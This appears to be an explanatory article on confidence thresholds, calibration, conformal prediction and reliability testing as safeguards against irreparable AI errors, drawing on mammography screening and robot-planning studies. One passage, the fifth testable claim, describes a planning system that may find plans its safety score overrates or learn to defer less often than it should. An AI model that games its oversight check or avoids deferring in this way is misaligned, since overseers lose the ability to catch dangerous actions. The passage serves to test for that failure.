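# Confidence thresholds as a safeguard against catastrophic AI errors

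## How a confidence threshold is meant to prevent a catastrophe

A confidence threshold is a rule for deciding when an automated system may act on its own. The system assigns a probability to each answer or proposed action and goes ahead only if that probability reaches a set level. Otherwise it stops, takes an action its designers assume is harmless, or passes the case to a person. Researchers have studied such rules since the 1950s, at first for machines that read printed characters. In machine learning, this work goes by the names "reject option", "selective classification" and "learning to defer".

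In AI safety, the rule has the harder task of preventing mistakes that nobody can repair. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines "catastrophe" as any irreparable harm, including a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, a serious medical error, and the crash of a robotic vehicle.

### The parts of the scheme

Breast-cancer screening is a good example because a tumour that screening misses may be untreatable by the time someone finds it. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) collected about 1.2 million mammography exams from eight German screening sites and simulated a threshold scheme on roughly 105,000 of them set aside for testing. A neural network classified each exam as normal or suspicious and gave a confidence score. It cleared the exams it confidently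 rated normal, raised a warning for those it confidently rated suspicious, and left the rest to a radiologist, who did not see its classification.

The scheme has four parts. The first is a confidence score, here the network's output for an exam. The second is a threshold, the level of confidence below which the system does not act on its own. The screening system has two thresholds, one for "normal" and one for "suspicious". The third is a fallback, a fixed action that is supposed to be safe until the matter is settled. Here, an exam that the network does not clear stays in the ordinary reading queue. The fourth is someone to defer to, in this case the radiologist. A system with a fallback but nobody to defer to can only abstain, meaning it gives no answer or takes no action.

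On exams from two sites not involved in its development, the network alone did worse than the average radiologist. It caught 84.6% of the cancers, compared with the radiologist's 87.2%, and correctly cleared 91.3% of the healthy exams, compared with 93.4%. Combining the two raised the radiologist's detection rate by 2.6 percentage points and the clearance rate by 1.0, while the network correctly handled 63.0% of exams without human help. The network was useful despite its lower accuracy because its confidence sorted the cases well. However, Vara, the company behind the network, funded the study, and the data included only cancers that screening had detected, so a tumour that everyone missed could not count as an error.

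### Right answers and safe actions

"Confidence" can mean the probability that an answer is right or the probability that an action is safe, and a threshold on one cannot replace a threshold on the other. Suppose the screening system narrows a diagnosis to two kinds of harmless cyst and assigns the likelier one a probability of 55%. That answer may well be wrong, but the error would do no harm. If the system instead assigns 99% to "normal" and 1% to "aggressive tumour", its answer is very probably right, but acting on it is far more dangerous than in the first case.

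*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) sets out a general rule that handles both cases. The system multiplies the probability of each possible truth by the loss its chosen answer would cause if that were the truth, then adds up the products. It should act only if this expected loss is below the loss from not acting. A threshold on the probability of being right is the special case in which every error causes the same loss.

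It also matters whether the rule is applied outside the model or learned by it. *GLiDE* (2026), which presents a fast decision model distilled from larger reasoning models, distinguishes the two. An operator can apply a threshold after the model has answered, and can change it at will. Alternatively, developers can add "I don't know" to the answers the model may choose from, so that the model learns from its training examples when to hold back. An application can use both.

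### Coverage and selective risk

Two quantities describe how a threshold performs. Coverage is the share of cases in which the system acts, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. The invented figures below describe a system that processes 10,000 exams and would get 500 wrong if it decided them all.

| Threshold | Exams decided by the system | Errors among them | Coverage | Selective risk |
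|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 500 | 100% | 5% |
| 90% | 8,000 | 120 | 80% | 1.5% |
| 99% | 5,000 | 15 | 50% | 0.3% |

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) treats the curve of risk against coverage as the complete performance profile of a classifier that can decline to answer. Either end of the curve is easy to reach but of little use. In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues point out that a model is inadequate if it nearly always answers but is often wrong, or if it is accurate but hardly ever answers.

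Raising the threshold either lowers coverage or leaves it unchanged. Its effect on selective risk depends on discrimination, which is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. If the 15 errors in the bottom row all had scores of 99.9%, raising the threshold to 99.8% would remove correct decisions and keep every error, so selective risk would rise.

### Chow's rule

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out where the threshold should lie. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) treats the reading of smudged or badly printed characters as a problem in decision theory. It assigns a loss to each outcome and chooses the decision with the lowest expected loss. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gives the general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate.

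The derivation is short. Let p be the probability that the system's answer is right, L the cost of an error and C the cost of deferring, and let a right answer cost nothing. Acting then costs (1 − p) × L on average, while deferring costs C whatever the truth turns out to be. The system should therefore act only if

(1 − p) × L < C, which is the same as p > 1 − C/L.

If an error is five times as bad as a deferral, the threshold is 80%. If it is 10,000 times as bad, the threshold is 1 − 1/10,000, or 99.99%. Even at 99.9% confidence, acting would then be on average ten times as bad as deferring, and at 99% it would be a hundred times as bad.

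*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) concludes from the rule that a system only needs to know which side of the threshold the probability falls on, not its exact value. With the threshold at 80%, a system that cannot tell 88% from 96% still makes the right choice. This helps much less at a threshold of 99.99%, because 99.98% and 99.995% fall on opposite sides and few estimation methods can tell them apart.

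The rule also assumes that p is the true probability. If it is, a threshold t provides two guarantees. First, every case on which the system acts has an error chance of at most 1 − t, so the selective risk cannot exceed 1 − t. Second, every deferred case has an error chance of more than 1 − t. Hellman and Raviv (1970) use this in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* to show that the share of cases deferred cannot exceed the system's error rate without deferral divided by 1 − t. A system that would err in 10% of all cases therefore defers at most half of them at a threshold of 80%. At 99.99%, the limit is far above 100%, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the system will ever act. Both guarantees fail if a reported 99.99% is really, say, 98%, so the system must first be calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches the actual frequency.

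A hospital can choose a confidence threshold without first deciding how many needless readings by a radiologist equal one missed tumour, a number that many people will say nobody can give. Franc and colleagues study a version of this problem, in which errors and rejections come in different units. One can fix the highest acceptable selective risk and then maximise coverage, or fix the lowest acceptable coverage and then minimise risk. They prove that both methods lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's, which accepts cases whose expected loss is below a cut-off and rejects those above it. The hospital's cut-off therefore still implies how many needless readings it treats as equal to one missed tumour.

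Deferring a case also carries the risk that the human expert gets it wrong. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) derives break-even thresholds that include both the expense of human review and the expert's error rate. The error rate can have a large effect. If the radiologist in the 10,000-to-1 example errs in 1% of deferred cases, and each error causes the same loss L, deferring costs C + 0.01 × L and the threshold drops from 99.99% to 98.99%. A very high threshold makes sense only if whoever receives the case is very reliable, or if there is a fallback that is close to harmless.

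Chow's threshold approaches 100% as the penalty for an error grows without limit. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) discusses this extreme, called "perfect selective classification", which Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener had studied in 2010. The algorithm keeps every hypothesis that fits the data so far and answers only where all of them agree. This reduces its coverage, but it never makes a mistake if the true hypothesis is among those it started with and the data contain no noise.

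### How small risks add up

Chow's rule applies to one decision at a time, but a deployed system makes thousands. Suppose each decision carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe and the decisions are independent. The chance of no catastrophe in 10,000 decisions is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one is about 63%. To reduce that to 1%, the risk per decision has to fall to about one in a million.

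Plaut and colleagues build this into their definition of safety, which multiplies together the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. Each chance is conditional on no catastrophe having happened before, so the formula holds even when the steps are not independent. The 63% figure, however, does assume independence. If the whole risk came from a single hidden flaw that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of existing and would ruin every decision at once if it did, the chance of any catastrophe would stay at 1 in 10,000.

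Screening data show what such rates look like in practice. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers 461,818 exams in Germany, of which the AI tagged 56.7% as normal. Among the women whose radiologists used the AI, 154,891 exams received that tag. Radiologists sent some of these for further evaluation anyway, and 20 turned out to be cancers. That is about one in 7,700, and it is a minimum because it excludes any cancers the radiologists also missed. "Normal" is an easy verdict to get right, since most women in a screening programme have no cancer. Yet even a verdict that was right more than 99.98% of the time, on these figures, kept producing misses at national scale. A screening programme can continue after a miss, but for a system that cannot recover from its first catastrophe, the figure to watch is the error rate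 multiplied by the number of decisions.

### Why an irreparable error is more than a costly one

Treating a catastrophe as an ordinary error with a very large L, and letting the system learn its limits from experience, does not work, according to Plaut and colleagues. Most learning algorithms with performance guarantees in effect try every possible behaviour and keep what does well. Their guarantees assume that the learner can recover from each attempt, either because actions have no lasting effect, as in some theoretical models, or because someone resets the system after each episode, as in others. A surgical robot cannot recover from a fatal cut, so it cannot learn in this way which cuts are fatal.

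A learner can meet the usual standard of success while its irreparable errors keep accumulating. Theorists measure "regret", the gap between the learner's performance and that of the best policy, and require the average regret per step to shrink to zero. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in its first 10,000 decisions and 1,000 in its first million. Its error rate has fallen from 1% to 0.1%, which counts as successful learning, but if the errors are irreparable, the total damage is ten times as large. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total probability of catastrophe, not just the average per step, to go to zero.

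The system also gets poor feedback. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), a later paper on the same model, notes that a system never observes the probability of catastrophe, only whether one occurred. If a system takes a 1% risk and no catastrophe follows, it receives the same signal as if it had taken no risk. Close calls sometimes hint at the danger, but not reliably. The warning therefore has to come before the system acts, either from its own uncertainty or from someone who already knows of the danger.

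### The argument in testable form

The case for a threshold depends on five claims. If all five are true, a dangerous action scores below the threshold and goes no further until a better judge has reviewed it. Each claim is about a particular system in a particular setting and can be tested.

1. The score is low whenever a catastrophe is near. Average accuracy is weak evidence for this, because the claim concerns the rare cases that matter most. The better test is to collect cases in which acting did serious harm, or would have, and look up the scores. There is a structural reason for doubt. According to Hendrickx and colleagues, models that learn only the link from inputs to answers, which include standard neural networks, can flag ambiguous cases but hold no information about how far an input lies from the training data. An exam from an unfamiliar type of scanner may get a confident verdict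 for that reason. Leibig and colleagues left the less common manufacturers, 12.3% of their exams, out of the evaluation, so their results cannot settle the matter for those machines.

2. The people in charge can set the threshold correctly. They need a defensible view of the costs and enough data to check that the error rate above the line is what they think it is. Leibig and colleagues chose their thresholds on one set of exams and tested them on others, including those from the two new sites, which is the right procedure. It becomes much harder to follow when the tolerable error rate is one in a million.

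3. The fallback is safe. Leaving a mammogram in the queue for a few days is harmless, and leaving it there for a year is not. Stopping is safe for a car in a car park and dangerous on a motorway. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) concludes from studies of high-stakes applications that abstention is valuable when it comes with a fallback suited to the workflow. Microsoft, in a design guide for AI products, lists ways in which fallbacks go wrong: the switch happens too late to help, or the user gets no clear signal of the hand-over and does not know how to take control. One can test a fallback by triggering it on purpose in all the conditions in which it might have to work.

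4. The human decides better than the system would have. The comparison has to be made on the deferred cases, which are the difficult ones, and under the workload that reviewers actually face. A single radiologist in the German data found 87.2% of the cancers that screening detected, so deferral brought in a good reader but hardly an infallible one. *READY or Not* (2026), which deals with AI agents in companies, accordingly counts human review as part of the system under evaluation and judges the human and the agent together on reliability, oversight and cost.

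5. The system's own choices do not undermine the score. A mammography network satisfies this without effort, since it has no influence on which exams arrive. A system that makes plans is in a different position, because it generates the very actions that the score is supposed to judge. If it searches through many plans for one that passes, it will tend to find those that the score overrates, and if its training rewards finished tasks, it may come to defer less often than it should. A test has to compare the score's error rate on actions that the system picked for itself with its error rate on actions that came from elsewhere.

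## Calibration and what it guarantees

Chow's rule needs the true probability of being right, which nobody can observe for a single case. Researchers therefore check a weaker property, calibration: of the answers a system gives at 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

P(the answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1,

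where the vertical bar means "given that". The definition carries over to confidence that an action is safe: of the actions with a safety figure of 80%, 80% do no harm.

### Scoring ten forecasts

The condition is impossible to check exactly, because confidence varies continuously and hardly any two cases share the same figure. The usual workaround is to sort the cases into bins, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of correct answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin.

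The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, does not use bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better.

In the invented example below, systems A and B give the same answers to ten questions and get seven right, but they report different confidence levels.

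| Questions | Answer | Confidence of A | Squared error of A | Confidence of B | Squared error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | right | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
| 6–7 | right | 60% | 0.16 | 70% | 0.09 |
| 8–10 | wrong | 60% | 0.36 | 70% | 0.49 |
| Average (Brier score) | | | 0.145 | | 0.21 |

System A was right on all five questions it answered with 90% confidence, a gap of 10 percentage points, and on two of the five it answered with 60% confidence, a gap of 20 points. Each bin holds half the questions, so System A's ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. System B reported 70% confidence every time and was right 70% of the time, so its ECE is zero.

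B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding when to defer. Any threshold up to 70% lets through all ten answers, including the three errors, and any higher threshold blocks them all. A is badly calibrated, but with a threshold of 80% it answers five questions and makes no mistakes. Unlike B's, A's confidence helps separate right answers from wrong ones, a property called discrimination. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, which is why A does better on it.

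A low ECE is also weak evidence about calibration at the top of the scale, where a safety threshold would lie. Guo and colleagues use 15 equal-width bins, so their top bin runs from 93.3% to 100%. If a system reports 99.99% confidence and is right 98% of the time, the gap in that bin is only two points, although the system errs 200 times as often as its confidence implies. For high-risk uses, they also describe the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin (0.20 for system A). It can reveal a bad bin that the average would hide, but in this example it too would be only two points.

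### Errors that calibration allows

If a calibrated system makes 10,000 decisions, each with 99% confidence, about 100 of them will be wrong. Suppose an error would be catastrophic in 100 of the 10,000 cases. The system could be wrong in exactly those 100 cases, right in the other 9,900, and still be perfectly calibrated. Calibration constrains how many errors there are at each level of confidence, but not which cases they fall in or how much harm they do.

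It helps to set the threshold on the probability that an action is safe, because the errors are then the harmful actions. But a calibrated probability is an average over many actions, so it can hide the dangerous ones. If a system rates 10,000 actions as 99% safe, each may carry a 1% risk, or 9,900 may be harmless and 100 certain to do damage, with the system unable to tell them apart. A better-informed judge could stop those 100, but a threshold on this probability treats all 10,000 the same way.

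*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example. A doctor gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, and the range is right for 95% of patients. It could still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as it is right for enough older patients to keep the overall rate at 95%.

### Calibration within subgroups

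An obvious remedy is to require calibration separately for the under-25s and for other groups. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced this requirement, called multicalibration, as a standard of fairness. The paper gives the example of a lender that assigns every member of a poor community the community's average chance of repaying a loan. The lender's figures are perfectly calibrated for the community as a whole, but they harm the members who would certainly repay.

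Multicalibration requires predictions to be calibrated within each group on a list, and the groups may overlap. Among the members of a group who receive the same prediction v, the average true probability must lie within a small tolerance of v. The learning algorithm repeatedly corrects the predictions until this condition holds. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the resulting predictor needs to be only slightly more complex than the rules that define the groups, and that applying the method to an existing predictor does not make it less accurate.

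The list of groups can be very long, but each group has to be recognisable before the outcome is known. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a forecast, made a year ahead, that each of ten days in one city has an 80% chance of rain. It rains on eight of them. The forecast was too pessimistic for the two sunny days, but nobody could have identified those days in advance. Similarly, the list can include "exams from this type of scanner" but not "cases in which the system will make a catastrophic error". Multicalibration therefore protects against a dangerous class of cases only if a person or a rule in the chosen family can identify that class beforehand.

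The groups also must not be too small. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' simplest bound on the number of labelled examples grows with the sixth power of one over the smallest group's share of the population, so halving that share multiplies the bound by 64. They also prove a better bound. The number of possible answers is another limit. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) concludes that full multicalibration is practically infeasible with more than a few classes.

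### Why no method can guarantee every single case

We cannot shrink the groups to a single patient without a further assumption. If no two patients have exactly the same measurements, the data contain at most one patient who matches the one in the surgery, and one outcome is not enough to tell a 70% chance from a 99% chance. Data about similar patients are informative only if similar patients have similar risks, and the data alone cannot establish that for every set of measurements. As Barber and colleagues explain, a finite sample cannot rule out a sudden jump in risk at exactly this patient's measurements.

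Vladimir Vovk, and later Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved this formally. If a method guarantees that its range contains the right value for every individual patient, whatever the distribution of the data, then its ranges have infinite expected length for almost all patients, which makes them too wide to be useful.

Barber and colleagues then tried a compromise, which requires the guarantee only for groups that make up at least a certain share of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to make errors rare enough across the whole population. If errors make up no more than 0.01% of all cases, then no group with at least 1% of cases can have an error rate above 1%, because its errors alone would exceed that 0.01%. Their main theorem is that no method does essentially better without assumptions about the data. A 99% guarantee for every group of at least that size is therefore about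 as hard to achieve as a 99.99% guarantee for the whole population.

For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether an action causes harm, *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) proves a limit on how precisely any distribution-free method can estimate the probability for an individual case. The limit does not depend on the sample size, so more data does not remove it. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) also proves that no test on a finite dataset can verify individual calibration for a forecaster that does not randomise. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) still lists these results among the fundamental limits of the field.

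Barber notes that inference about individuals becomes possible if we assume that the probability follows a known type of formula, as in linear regression. A claim that a system gives the true risk of a particular action is then only as reliable as that assumption.

### How abstaining can widen the gap between groups

A confidence threshold can raise average accuracy but do little for some groups, or make their results worse. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained standard models on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text, then gradually raised the threshold and recorded each group's accuracy.

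Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. In MultiNLI, where the task is to judge how two sentences are logically related, accuracy in the worst group was 65% when the model answered everything and 75% when it abstained on half of all cases. Accuracy in the second-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between the two groups grew from 12 points to 20. In CelebA, a set of portraits in which the model had to identify hair colour, accuracy in the worst group fell as the threshold rose, because the model was more likely to be wrong about that group when it was more confident.

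The cause is a misleading cue. One of the datasets contains chest X-rays, and the model has to detect fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to use the tube as a sign of fluid. It then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no tube. These patients matter most to find because they may not have been diagnosed yet. A model that relies on the tube can classify such a patient as healthy with high confidence, so a confidence threshold doesn't catch the error.

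Jones and colleagues also prove when to expect this. They give each case a score equal to the model's confidence, with a minus sign if the answer is wrong. If the distribution of these scores is symmetric and meets a mild condition on its shape, raising the threshold improves accuracy if the model is right at least half the time when it answers every case, and lowers accuracy otherwise. For a model that is right in 90% of all cases but only 40% of a small group's cases, raising the threshold will then improve overall accuracy while reducing accuracy for the group.

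Training models to minimise the error on whichever group is doing worst largely solved the problem. Abstention then improved accuracy for every group. However, the training data have to record which group each case belongs to, and they cannot do that if nobody has noticed that patients without tubes are a separate group.

### Temperature scaling

The standard fix for a miscalibrated network is temperature scaling. A network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer. It turns these into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a number T, the temperature, before this step. With two possible answers and logits of 4 and 0, the network's confidence in the more likely one is 98.2%. With T = 2, the logits become 2 and 0, and the confidence drops to 88.1%. Developers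 choose the T that makes the probabilities best fit a set of held-out cases.

Guo and colleagues popularized the method in 2017, after finding that the larger networks of the time were more accurate than earlier ones but much more overconfident. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3% on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. Guo's team traced the overconfidence partly to long training. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can improve its training score only by becoming more confident, and that confidence carries over to new cases where it is wrong.

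Dividing by T never changes which answer has the highest probability, so accuracy stays the same. With two possible answers, the cases also stay in the same order of confidence. The same errors therefore still rank highest, and the trade-off between coverage and selective risk is unchanged. But an operator who sets the threshold at 95% gets an error rate closer to 5% at that confidence level. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), which compares later families of image models, uses temperature scaling as a baseline because it removes differences in the overall level of confidence. Temperature scaling does not protect a hidden group with confident errors, and it assumes that future cases resemble the held-out ones.

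### Conformal prediction

Temperature scaling often works, but it comes with no guarantee. Conformal prediction, which Vovk and others developed, produces a set of answers instead of a single one and guarantees that the set contains the right answer with a chosen probability, say 90%. The common "split" version has four steps.

1. Collect cases with known right answers that the model did not see in training. These are the calibration set. Suppose there are 99 of them.
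2. For each case, look up the confidence the model assigned to the right answer and subtract it from 1. A high score means that the model rated the truth as improbable.
3. Sort the 99 scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th. The general rule is to take the score at position (N + 1) × 0.9, rounded up, where N is the number of cases. Suppose this score is 0.85.
4. For a new case, put into the set every answer whose confidence is at least 1 − 0.85, or 15%.

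The new case also has a score, but nobody can compute it without knowing the right answer. If the new case is the same sort of case as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and whenever it is, the set contains the right answer.

The
 precise term for "the same sort of case" is exchangeability. *NL2RCtrl* (2026), which applies conformal methods to controller design, defines cases as exchangeable if reordering them doesn't change their joint probability. Independent draws from a single source are exchangeable. If the system moves to a different hospital, or the world changes after calibration, the new cases are generally not exchangeable with the calibration cases, and the guarantee no longer holds.

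The model does not have to be good or calibrated, but the sets are larger when it is poor. A good model's sets are small and often contain a single answer. The system can then act when the set contains one answer and defer otherwise. When nobody is available to take the case, a cautious decision-maker can use the set directly. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) says that the best choice for someone who knows only the set and wants to protect against the worst case is the action whose worst outcome, across all the answers in the set, is least bad. If the set is "cyst or tumour", this probably means a biopsy.

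The 90%, however, is an average over all the cases that might arrive and all the calibration sets that someone might have collected. The same kind of average allowed the doctor to be wrong about everyone under 25. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) objects that conformal methods in general do not directly assure a user that a particular prediction is reliable.

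### A robot that asks for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a robot planner built at Princeton University and Google DeepMind that uses this procedure to decide when to consult a person. In one of the paper's examples, someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The metal bowl could damage the microwave or start a fire.

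KnowNo has a language model write four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and adds a fifth option, E, for "an option not listed here". The model then chooses among the five, and the probability it assigns to each letter serves as its confidence in that option. Conformal prediction uses these probabilities to select a set of options. If the set contains one option, the robot carries it out. If it contains more, the robot shows them to a person, who picks the right one or stops the robot if none is right. KnowNo's calibration set contained 400 scenarios, and the method used a stricter form of the guarantee, which holds with 99% probability for that particular calibration set.

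In the kitchen, the researchers set the target at 85% and compared KnowNo with two alternatives. "Simple Set" adds options in order of confidence until their total confidence passes a threshold, which the researchers tuned to give the same rate of correct plans. "No Help" always carries out the most likely option.

| Method | Plan correct | Task completed | Robot asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
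| KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| No Help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its target for correct plans and asked for help less often than Simple Set. The share of completed tasks was still well below 85%, because the guarantee covers the choice of plan and depends on the robot perceiving the objects correctly and being able to carry out the plan. It also depends on the person always answering correctly. When Ren and colleagues replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour options D and E, plans were still correct 87% of the time, but the robot needed help in 86% of cases.

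The 85% guarantee applies to all scenarios together, including those in which a person made the choice. It does not limit the error rate to 15% when the robot acts alone, which is the more important figure for safety. In the kitchen results, the robot acted alone in 33% of cases, and the plan was wrong in 13% of all cases. If every wrong plan had come from the robot acting alone, its error rate in those cases would have been 39%. The guarantee would allow this, though nothing in the paper suggests that it happened. The distinction matters in the microwave example because a person who sees no good option can stop the robot, but if the set contains only "put the metal bowl in the microwave", the robot does so without asking.

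Tasks with several steps raise a further problem because the robot's earlier actions affect what it sees later, so the steps are not exchangeable. Ren and colleagues solved this by treating a whole task as one case and scoring it by the lowest confidence that the right option received at any step. In 50 trials of a food-sorting task with a target of 75%, the robot completed 74%, compared with 38% without help. It asked a person for help at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the trials. *CoFineLLM* (2025), a later planner, scores each mission the same way.

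### Controlling losses instead of errors

Conformal prediction counts every miss equally, whether the robot picks the wrong soft drink or the metal bowl. Conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues developed, replaces the count with a loss between 0 and 1 that the user defines, so that a dangerous mistake can weigh more than a trivial one. The procedure chooses the least cautious setting, for instance the lowest threshold, for which

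(total loss on the n calibration cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the highest acceptable average loss. With 999 calibration cases and a limit of 1%, the total loss may be at most 9. The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the next case brings the greatest possible loss. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) points out that split conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise.

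The original guarantee requires that a more cautious setting never increases the loss. The number of errors a system makes by acting meets this condition, because raising the threshold can only remove decisions. Selective risk can rise with the threshold, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. Two recent papers address losses of this kind. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof actually depends on the procedure being stable, in a precise technical sense, so other stable procedures can replace the original one. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* instead bounds how far the risk can exceed its target.

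*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) gives guarantees for two kinds of risk, and which one to control is a separate choice. The first is the expected loss over all cases, where a case on which the system abstains counts as zero. The second is the average loss per case on which the system acts. Suppose there are 10,000 cases, each error counts as a loss of 1, and the limit is 1%. If the system acts on only 200 cases, the first limit allows 100 expected errors among them, and the second allows about 2. If it acts on all 10,000, the second limit allows 100.

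Bai and Jin recommend the limit on total loss when there is a fixed budget for risk. Irreparable harm fits that description because the total is what counts. However, this limit alone would let a system use its whole budget on a few very risky actions, so a designer would have good reason to impose both limits.

The method for the total limit uses the calibration data to compute a non-negative number E for each new case, chosen so that E × the unknown loss is at most 1 on average. The system acts only if E is at least 1/α. Whenever it acts, α × E is at least 1, so the loss is no greater than α × E × loss. The average of that product is at most α, which is the required limit.

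An average over actions can hide one dangerous type of action. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) gives the example of a treatment policy that is safe on average but unsafe when it recommends surgery, and develops guarantees that hold for each action separately. The guarantee for surgery is still an average, but only over the patients for whom the policy recommends it.

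All these methods can meet a strict error limit by abstaining, and Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates the minimum abstention required. A system that would err in a share μ of all cases must abstain on at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of them to meet a target of α. This minimum assumes a confidence score that ranks every error below every right answer. Real scores don't separate them fully, so actual abstention is higher. For a 72-billion-parameter language model with a 24% error rate when extracting names from text, a 10% target requires abstention on at least 15.6% of cases. For a 3-billion-parameter model with a 42% error rate, it requires at least 35.6%.

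Kotte, an independent researcher, also tested how often a threshold can be certified. In 716 combinations of model, dataset and confidence score, with target error rates of 20% or less, the most successful of three methods certified a threshold in 80. The models were open ones that have since been overtaken by more accurate systems, for which certification would be easier. But the targets were lenient for preventing catastrophes, and the procedure allowed a 10% chance that a certified threshold would miss its target. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides guarantees on both how often a model answers and how often its answers are right, and reports that 75% of the answers given were correct. A one-in-four error rate may be acceptable for a search assistant, but a threshold meant to prevent irreparable harm would need an error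 rate thousands of times lower.

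## How much evidence a very high threshold needs

Suppose a developer claims that a system causes harm at most once in every million actions it takes above its threshold. The most direct evidence would be a long series of trials without a failure, and a short calculation gives the required length.

### The rule of three

Let p be the true chance of failure in one trial, and suppose the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. At some value of p, a clean series would be just 5% likely:

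(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. This is known as the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. A developer therefore needs about three million failure-free trials to support a failure rate of one in a million, and about 30,000 to support the 0.01% error rate behind a 99.99% threshold.

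A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the developer would then need 4.7 million trials. The test is also hard for a good system to pass. A system that fails exactly once in a million times has only a 5% chance of completing three million trials without a failure. To have a 95% chance, a system must fail no more than about once in 58 million times.

Only cases in which the system acts count as trials, so at 50% coverage the developer has to collect six million cases, and someone has to find out the outcomes of those in which the system acted. Even with no misses, the 154,891 "normal" tags in the German mammography data would have supported a bound of only about one in 52,000. Conformal risk control also requires at least 999,999 calibration cases for a limit of one in a million, even if the loss is zero in all of them.

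The trials must also match the conditions in which the system will work. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the reliability of the same operating system differs greatly from one site to another, and that nobody knew how to convert a figure measured in one environment to another. If the harm would be irreparable, the developer cannot run the trials live, and must either simulate them or have a person check each proposed action before it takes effect.

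### Why testing cannot establish extreme reliability

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. A common requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to measure a very low failure rate by testing. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight has a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. Producing one failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with a single copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side.

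Developers also repair the bugs they find, and a "reliability growth model" predicts the failure rate after the next repair from the rates after earlier ones. In one program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the airliner target, and finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures are found early, and the remaining ones rarely cause failures. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

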